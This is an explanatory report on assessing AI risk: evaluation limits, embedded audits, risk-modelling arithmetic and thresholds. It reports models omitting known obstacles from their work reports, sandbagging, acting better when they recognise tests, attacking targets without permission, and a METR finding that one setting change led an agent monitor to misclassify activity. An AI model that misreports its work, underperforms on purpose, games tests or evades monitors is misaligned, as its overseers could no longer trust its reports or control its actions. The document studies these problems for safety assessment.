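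Models may have some access to their own states. In another Anthropic study later in 2025, researchers planted the activation pattern for a concept inside a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A bank could hardly rely on such self-reports to learn why an applicant was refused.

A model's report on its work can mislead by omission. OpenAI tests whether a model mentions the obstacles it met, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about. A user who asked only for a summary might think the work was complete.

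An assessor can check an explanation by changing the factor it mentions. If the explanation for a refusal is low income, the assessor can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and run the application again. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation was incomplete or false. If the result is an approval, income mattered in that case. The check becomes laborious when several factors interact. For example, an applicant's postal code might matter only for people below a certain income.

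### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

Failure in a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than success. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. Without enough of it, a test result is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

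Safety training can hide an ability. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1%), about what guessing would achieve.

The model still had the knowledge, but internal patterns associated with harm interacted with a pattern associated with refusal and drew the model's attention away from the correct option. When the researchers suppressed the refusal pattern, accuracy returned to 93%, or 120 correct answers. Goel and colleagues present this result as preliminary, and it concerns a small, older model. But tests for dangerous abilities often have to mention harm, so a poor score may show only that safety training worked under the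 conditions of the test. Someone who found a way around the refusals could still get the answers. This is why some outside evaluators also test versions of a model without the usual refusals.

In principle, a model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the results of a game in which one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions and another team tried to identify them with ten detection methods. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Training a model briefly on a correct example brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

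Researchers had trained these models to underperform, so the game measures how well the detection methods work and does not estimate how often models sandbag on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### Models that recognise tests

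A model can also behave unusually well because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen without any plan to deceive. A test scenario may simply look artificial, for example because a password has been left in a convenient place, and resemble situations in which the model learned to be careful.

Henry describes an unusually direct measurement from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic put the model through 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. Researchers then looked for the internal patterns that represented this suspicion. They found one by comparing the model's activations when it read "The following is a fictional scenario" with those for "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed such patterns and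 ran the scenarios again.

| Condition | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, suspicion suppressed, most settings | 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, suspicion suppressed, worst settings | 8–9% |
| The previous model | About 11% |

Altering random patterns had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the researchers had simply damaged the model. Even in the worst settings, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, the original result of zero was too optimistic a forecast of how the model behaves in situations it believes are real.

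A short formula shows how much recognition can distort a result. If a model recognises a share q of the tests, misbehaves at a rate a when it does and at a rate b when it doesn't, the test measures:

observed rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it takes to be real. The measured misbehaviour rate is then 1%, a fifth of the rate to expect when the model takes its situation to be real. In a test of 100 scenarios, only about 20 would provide evidence about that higher rate, and the model would behave well in all 20 in more than a third of such tests. The assessor also has to know how often the model recognises a test, which it may do without writing that it has.

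This makes some recent improvements hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it has no permission to attack. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training could explain the drop, as OpenAI suggests. But Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of when it is being evaluated, sometimes without showing it, so part of the improvement might disappear outside the test.

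OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The results don't prove this, because the newer model may only be more open about suspecting that it is being tested, and OpenAI's measurements can't fully distinguish greater openness from greater awareness.

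Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has added more realistic settings and 70 new scenarios to Petri, its automated auditing tool. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Real tasks contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, but they rarely contain the temptations that worry assessors most, and adding them may make the test easier to recognise.

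Anthropic's *Risk Report* combines alignment tests with other evidence to argue that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely to affect the company's models across all situations. It also draws on experience with earlier models, on what happened when the company designed training processes to produce bad behaviour, and on a review of the training it actually used. Including evidence about training is sensible because a model that recognises a test can't change the record of how it was trained, although most of that record is inside the company.

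### What outside assessors gain from access

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it requests through an online interface. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that evaluators also work inside the developer's offices, with access like an employee's. The research organisation GovAI published the proposal in September.

| Access | What an assessor can do with it | What remains hard to learn |
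|---|---|---|
| Requests through an interface | Sample the model's behaviour | Whether it recognised the test or hid an ability |
| Activations, weights or further training | Use probes, suppress suspicion, bring out hidden abilities | How the developer uses and monitors the model |
| Internal systems, staff and documents | Test real safeguards, question engineers, compare records with practice | Anything the developer's own experts don't know |

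The Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows the value of the second level, because nobody could have suppressed the model's suspicion through an ordinary interface. The first embedded assessment, in March 2026, shows the value of the third, because it found a flaw that questioning the model would not have revealed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

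Being on site also helps assessors notice what they haven't received. During a visit to OpenAI, investigators from METR and Redwood Research asked how the company had assembled the data they were analysing, then requested a fuller set of transcripts. But the visit lasted only six days, the investigators had no direct access to data from the infrastructure involved, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

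Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months. Assessors would have the same access as the developer's employees who do similar work. The developer could refuse further requests only if it gave the assessors a specific reason. It could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that are merely embarrassing.

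Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving assessors this kind of access. Assessors may overhear trade secrets, and a court may later order the handover of evidence they find, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. If assessments stay voluntary, a company that accepts one takes on legal risks that others can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised visits, company-owned computers and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor, measures that banking and nuclear inspectors already use. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators such access, but few organisations are qualified to use it.

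Access of this kind can overcome secrecy, and an assessment team can hire the expertise it lacks, but neither makes it possible to understand the inner workings of an opaque model. The assessors would know about as much as the developer's own staff. That would be a large improvement for the public, but both groups would still have to rely on tests.

### The comparison with medicines

Relying on tests is normal in medicine. Doctors had used aspirin for about 70 years before research published in 1971 explained how it relieves pain. Regulators approve a drug mainly because trials show that it helps more than it harms, and one could argue that they should treat AI models the same way.

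A drug trial can measure a drug's effects even when nobody fully understands how the drug works, because of how researchers choose and compare patients. They define who the drug is for, recruit people from that group, and randomly assign each person to the drug or a placebo. If 4% of those who take the drug develop a rash and 1% of those who take the placebo do, the drug probably causes a rash in about 3% of such patients. Doctors can expect a similar rate in later patients of the same kind.

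The same reasoning can work for a model with a fixed job. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise discharge letters. The hospital can pick past letters at random, have doctors check the model's summaries, and compare the errors with those in summaries written by staff. The result should hold for next month's letters if the model version and instructions stay the same and the letters are similar. Approval would cover only this use, much as a regulator approves a drug for particular conditions.

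Nobody can sample the tasks that a general-purpose assistant will be given. A drug trial samples the population that doctors intend to treat, and human bodies change slowly. But people invent new tasks for a model after its release, partly because they discover what it can do, and some deliberately search for requests that make it misbehave. A developer can sample last month's conversations, but next month's may include tasks that did not exist at the time of the test.

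Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions that no trial has covered. In the late 1950s, companies sold the sedative thalidomide without adequate tests in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The problem is milder in medicine because a doctor who knows which patients a trial excluded can take extra care with them, while an assessor may have no description of the situations missing from a test of an AI assistant.

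Regulators also know more about a drug than its trial results. Its chemical structure, laboratory experiments and measurements of how long it stays in the body help them predict which other drugs it may interact with. Researchers often hide from patients and doctors who is taking the placebo, because people who know may behave differently. The drug itself can't recognise a trial, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, so testers have to hide the test from the model.

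Trials of AI systems also differ from drug trials in who might be harmed. A drug trial looks for side effects mostly in people who agreed to take the drug, and researchers can examine them afterwards. If a bank ran a randomised trial of its AI debt-collection agent, it could follow the borrowers in each group, but it would also have to follow the employers, relatives and strangers the agent might contact, none of whom had joined the trial.

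## Estimating the likelihood and size of harm

Even a test that samples real use perfectly can miss a rare failure. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 10,000 tasks, chosen at random from the tasks users give it, and finds no dangerous failure. How reassuring this result is depends on how often people will use the assistant.

### What a clean test proves

Let p be the chance of failure in any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean result unlikely, so the assessor can work out which rate would produce one only 5% of the time:

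(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

An assessor who sees no dangerous failures in n tests of an AI assistant can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%. If people use the assistant 100 million times a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 30,000 dangerous failures a day.

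| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. A single failure in the tests would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Showing that a failure rate is very low by testing alone can take too long to be practical. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives US aviation rules as an example of a concrete limit. They allow catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing such a rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A software developer could run 100,000 copies at once and finish in less than four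 years, but would probably have replaced the model by then.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If graders catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Tests that a model can distinguish from real use may not count at all. If that leaves only 2,000 of the 10,000, the limit rises to 0.15%, or 150,000 failures a day. Asking the same 100 questions 100 times also doesn't amount to 10,000 independent tests.

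Attackers make the likelihood of harm harder to estimate because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets dangerous help from an assistant. A random test of 10,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including one. But if a thousand people each try 10,000 prompts, they make ten million attempts and have a 63% chance of at least one success, even by guessing blindly. In practice they do better, since they can vary prompts that nearly worked. Anyone who succeeds can publish the prompt, which may then work almost every time for people who copy it. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack. Ordinary use also changes, and a measured failure rate holds only for the mix of tasks that the developer sampled.

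### Building an estimate from parts

Nobody can run 10,000 trial attacks on real companies to see how many succeed with an AI's help. For events that can't be tested this way, assessors split the path to harm into steps, estimate each step and combine the results, as engineers do with fault trees. This method is difficult to apply to AI because the numbers needed for each step are hard to find.

Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI, ask assessors for broad bands instead of exact probabilities. An assessor might judge that a step has between a 1% and a 10% chance of happening, and must write down the evidence and assumptions behind that choice. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues, the method estimates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities:

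P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the assessor chooses 10–100% for the first term and 1–10% for each of the others. The result lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A regulator willing to accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 couldn't tell from that range whether the system passed.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to get more detailed estimates. In its method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe, assessors first choose a few representative scenarios from a much larger number. In cybersecurity, the listed types of attacker, target and attack combine into 560 possible scenarios. Assessors then estimate the yearly harm in each chosen scenario, first without AI and then with AI of a given ability.

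### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

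The calculation without AI is short:

yearly loss = groups × attacks per group × chance of success × loss per success

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

This amounts to 128 successful attacks a year. Most of the loss from each attack is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The ransom adds $165,000 on average, because only about 30% of victims pay one, at about $550,000 each.

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. Attackers have to get into the network, run their software, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and so on, and in the model a failure at any step ends the attack. Each probability assumes that the previous steps succeeded, so they can be multiplied even though the steps are related.

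To add AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench to represent AI in late 2025. From each score, they identified the hardest task that a model with that score could be expected to solve. They then asked experts questions such as how likely a group would be to get into the firm's network if it used an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

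The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the five "experts" behind the loss estimates below, each with a different career in cybersecurity. In each of 100,000 runs, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculated the loss. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results.

| Factor | Without AI | With 2025 AI, most likely value | With 2025 AI, 5–95% range |
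|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 4–58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 71–588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.4–15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million | $0.70 million | $0.28–1.84 million |
| Total yearly loss | $102 million | $103 million | $8.8 million–$1.75 billion |

The figures without AI come from multiplying best guesses, while the most likely values with AI are the peaks of very lopsided distributions. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that AI makes attacks less likely to succeed or adds only $1 million to the loss. Multiplying the most likely values for the separate steps with AI gives a chance of success of about 11%, and doing the same for the whole calculation gives a loss of about $260 million. These results are fairer to compare with the figures without AI, but the comparison is still rough because the most likely values of several lopsided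 quantities don't multiply into the most likely total. The summary figure can more than double depending on how someone combines the same estimates.

The range is so wide because uncertainties multiply. Suppose each of four factors could plausibly be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be about nine times too high or too low (3 to the power of √4). If all four estimates are off in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81.

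Even estimates of harm without AI rest on weak data. Criminals don't report how many attacks they attempt, and victims often keep quiet. The security company Coveware puts the average ransom payment at about $550,000, while CrowdStrike, another security company, puts it at $2.73 million. Two sources suggest around 30% of victims pay, but a Sophos survey found that 56% had paid and got their data back.

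An average based on a sample can also be far too low if the sample misses rare, extreme losses. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion. The true average is about $11 million, but about 60% of the time a sample of 50 attacks would include no $1 billion attack, and its average would be $1 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not have allowed enough for such extremes, and recommend modelling them separately. They also count harm only in dollars, which leaves out the distress of people whose medical records criminals publish.

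For an AI that could solve the hardest tasks the researchers selected from two benchmarks, the most likely loss was $196 million, and the top of the range was $2.9 billion. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, because models have improved a great deal since 2025.

### How far experts disagree

For the ransomware scenario, the researchers also consulted human experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. A complete set of answers had 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and each estimate included a range and a written reason. The experts answered alone, discussed their differences in an online workshop, and then answered again. This version of the Delphi method lets experts learn from one another's reasons without forcing them to agree.

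The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. The gap was much larger for quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. The human experts also differed more from one another on quantities than on probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows the maximum number of criminal groups.

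Some answers suggest the task was too hard or too tedious. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts made stranger mistakes, such as sometimes predicting less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks. In two of the nine scenarios, including espionage by a leading state, their answers implied that 2025 AI would reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower than the original data justified.

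Language models can simulate expert judgments quickly, while human experts may need weeks or months to complete one scenario. But a language model's estimate of the danger of language models is questionable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. More capable models might even bias their answers deliberately. The workshop experts still wanted to see whether the approach could work, because so few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of harm.

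Human reviewers can catch at least some bad estimates. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe secretly changing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the full set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and a familiar kind of attack, and he had no way to check a probability that nobody knows.

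### Updating an estimate

A risk estimate also has to change when new evidence arrives, and Bayesian networks are one way to update it. Each network is a diagram in which nodes represent uncertain things, such as how well an AI writes fraudulent emails, and arrows show which nodes influence which. The user gives each node a starting probability, or a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes that influence it. When the user enters a new observation, the software recalculates the other probabilities.

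Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose such networks for judging when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous, and use phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money) as their case study. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, the chance that losses exceed an agreed limit is 50%, and if it can't, 10%. The overall chance is:

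0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

Now testers find that volunteers are often fooled by the model's emails. Suppose a model of expert quality would produce this result 90% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the model is of expert quality:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

The chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 27%. If the testers then repeated nearly the same test and entered the result as independent evidence, the 43% would become 69%, even though they had learned very little. A good network would include a node for whatever the two tests have in common.

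Bayesian networks can combine test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion, and they let people who disagree see which number they disagree about. But these networks require many numbers. A yes-or-no node that depends on five other yes-or-no nodes needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

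Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Some experts at the workshop doubted that the available data justified complicated models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. Adding factors also increases the number of pairs that might be related, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current models treat the factors as independent, but an AI good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

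### Checking a model of events that have not happened

Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. No such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI, and models of these catastrophes are meant to help prevent the events that would create them. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues call validation one of the least developed parts of the field and don't offer a solution.

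Assessors can partly check a risk model by varying each input to see how much the result changes. If doubling the assumed number of attackers leaves a decision unchanged, an error in that number matters less. They can also build several models on different assumptions and compare the results, as climate scientists do. Agreement between the models is some reassurance, though models that share the same poor data can agree and all be wrong. Assessors can also test a single part of a model, for example by measuring whether an AI helps beginners complete one step of an attack.

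The experts at the workshop also suggested that many current risk models give only a lower limit on total risk, because they cover a few of the vast number of possible scenarios. Such a limit can prove that a system is too dangerous, if the harms in those scenarios already exceed what society accepts, but it can't prove that a system is safe.

### Trials with and without AI

Many assessments estimate marginal risk rather than total risk. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world without the system. A chatbot that repeats instructions from a library book may add very little risk, however alarming the instructions are.

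A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure part of this difference. Researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI and let the others use only the internet, then compare how well each group does. AI developers call the difference "uplift".

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

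Anthropic found a larger effect when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, without its safeguards, scored 63%. These scores measure the quality of the plans, so they don't show whether participants could have carried them out.

Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 beginners attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who had AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate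 on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That range includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit, so the trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. A trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. The original trial did provide good evidence that models of that time didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists.

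The trial's results came out in February 2026, and by then developers had released several stronger models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give this as a reason to rely on benchmarks, since evidence from a trial applies to one model and quickly goes out of date. Benchmarks are faster, but researchers then have to guess what a score means for people in a laboratory, which is what the trial was meant to find out. Researchers could save some time on trials by keeping the tasks the same and reusing the results of the group without AI, since people's unaided abilities should change slowly.

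Some trials are impossible, such as one that randomly assigns AI to state intelligence agencies and counts the secrets they steal. Even a perfect trial would measure only the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds, not how many people want to cause harm or how many of them would try if they believed an AI could help.

According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues, the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how likely they are. By the rule of three, 20 years without a given kind of attack is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15 a year, or one every seven years. That limit is too high to be very reassuring, and it assumes that the next 20 years will resemble the last.

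### Baselines that drift

The result of any comparison depends on the baseline. Many developers compare a new model with AI models that are already available. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the previous one, and ten releases in a row each add exactly 10%:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Every release passes, but the risk is now 2.6 times what it was at the start, and after 20 releases it would be 6.7 times. If the developer had instead compared each model with the original situation and set a limit of 50% above it, the fifth release would have failed, because the risk by then was about 1.6 times the original (1.1⁵).

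In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues criticise developers' safety frameworks for comparing new models with earlier AI instead of with people who have no AI. They argue that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

Developers have a reason to use the moving baseline, since keeping a new model off the market prevents little harm if criminals can already download an equally capable one. But several developers can use this argument at once. Suppose three companies each have a model that would raise the number of successful attacks from 100 to 150 a year, and releasing more than one of the models would not raise it further. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, given that the other two are going ahead. Together the releases add 50 attacks a year, but these attacks don't appear in any company's assessment.

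Comparing a model with existing ones shows what a single release changes, while comparing it with a world without AI shows how far the total risk has risen. An assessor can report both, but the second comparison is getting harder to make. The ransomware study could use figures from the years before criminals adopted AI widely. According to the workshop paper, data on attacks carried out without AI will be difficult to find as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Trials that forbid some participants to use AI may then be the only source of such data, and those participants will be used to having its help.

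### Numbers for harms nobody has listed

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Critics such as Fry think some AI harms are uncertain in this sense. If nobody can say what might happen, they argue, a probability is just a guess that looks like a measurement, and people may trust it more than they should.

People who build risk models defend numerical estimates on practical grounds. Without numbers, people still decide whether to release a system, but they don't state their guesses about the risk. A written estimate lets others find exactly where they disagree. They can also check it against what happens. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses from cybercrime by ten and losses stay flat, its makers have to explain why. A prediction that AI will increase losses "significantly" is much harder to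 refute.

The case for using numbers is good for harms that someone has described, but weaker for harms that nobody has. Probability models can include a "leak" term for every route to harm that the modellers left out. Suppose attackers have two known ways into a network, with a 10% and a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. A leak term of 5% raises this to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 32%. SaferAI's method omits the leak term for simplicity, which in effect gives unknown routes a probability of zero. Almost any other number would be more realistic, but there is little evidence for choosing one.

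Statistics can sometimes estimate the probability of harms that nobody can list in advance. The mathematician I. J. Good published one method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as roughly the share of past observations that are the only one of their kind. If a database contains 200 AI incidents and 30 of them are one of a kind, there is about a 15% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. But the method works only if future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, which is doubtful when the technology changes every few months. It also doesn't estimate how bad the new kind of harm will be.

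An unusual scenario can become real within months, as events in 2026 showed. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues defended their preference for familiar kinds of attack by saying that novel ones were probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. One of their examples of a novel scenario was AI agents acting as attackers in their own right. Within eight months, agents from several developers had broken into outside organisations during tests, with no criminal group involved. The claim may still have been correct in dollar terms, because ransomware costs victims far more than those incidents are known to have cost. But a list of criminal groups and their methods would have missed attacks that came from an AI developer's own tests.

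Whether a rough number is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would halve the losses in the ransomware scenario. It is worth buying if those losses exceed $4 million, and every estimate in the table's range, from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, does. The human experts expected larger losses, so their estimates also support buying it. But if a regulator wanted to forbid any model that allowed more than $500 million of such losses a year, the same range would be too wide to show whether a model complied, because it runs from well below the limit to more than three times the limit.

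## Decisions made without a reliable risk estimate

Developers must decide whether to release a model even when the estimate of its risk is too imprecise to compare with any limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests basing the decision on two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. It might require, for example, that a model add no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards.

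Risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. A model with an alarming ability may do little damage if criminals can't get access to it or their targets are well defended. But risk estimates are unreliable, and testers can measure abilities with much less uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions.

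In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks on hospitals a year and 20, or 2%, succeed. A regulator will accept at most ten more successful attacks a year because of AI, which would bring the total to 30, or 3% of attempts. The developer works out how capable a model would have to be to raise the success rate to 3%, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that capable. After that, the developer only has to test how capable each model is.

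The threshold still depends on the figure of 1,000 attempts. If criminals make 3,000, the same threshold allows 30 extra successes. If AI leads more people to try, 1,500 attempts at the old success rate of 2% would reach the regulator's limit even if no attacker became more skilful. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

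Fixing a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company can still produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that estimate easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack. An assessor who judges only whether a group could obtain the materials has less opportunity to influence the final estimate.

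### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries do compare risk estimates with numerical limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. In UK nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those two figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

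Nobody flies an aircraft for a billion hours to check it. Engineers calculate the figure from the parts. If each of two control systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours:

0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001

Risk limits work in aviation because the industry knows how often its parts fail, from long experience of similar parts in similar aircraft. Regulators approve a particular design, and the manufacturer can't change it substantially without further approval. The industry also has a clear, agreed unit of exposure, the flight-hour. A nuclear plant stays in one place, and US regulators apply one limit to people living within a mile of it and another to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models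 almost everywhere.

The calculations can still be wrong. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis of the 737 MAX that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a fault in a new flight-control system. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators could trace the cause to that system, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the system.

Engineering doesn't determine the limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from somewhere else. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits, though the maritime industry tried, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific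 discovery may be worth far more to society than it earns for the developer.

A copied risk limit can also mean something different depending on whether it applies to each hazard or to all of them together. The US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is nearly the same as the previous total of 90 in a million. An AI developer that divided its model's risks into ten categories and applied a limit of one in a million to each would accept a total risk of ten in a million.

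### Three stand-ins for risk

Nobody can estimate the risk of a general-purpose model well enough to apply risk limits strictly, so lawmakers and companies rely on things that are easier to observe.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest. Engineers commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

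6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model is just below that threshold, and would be just above it if it were trained on 17 trillion tokens. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

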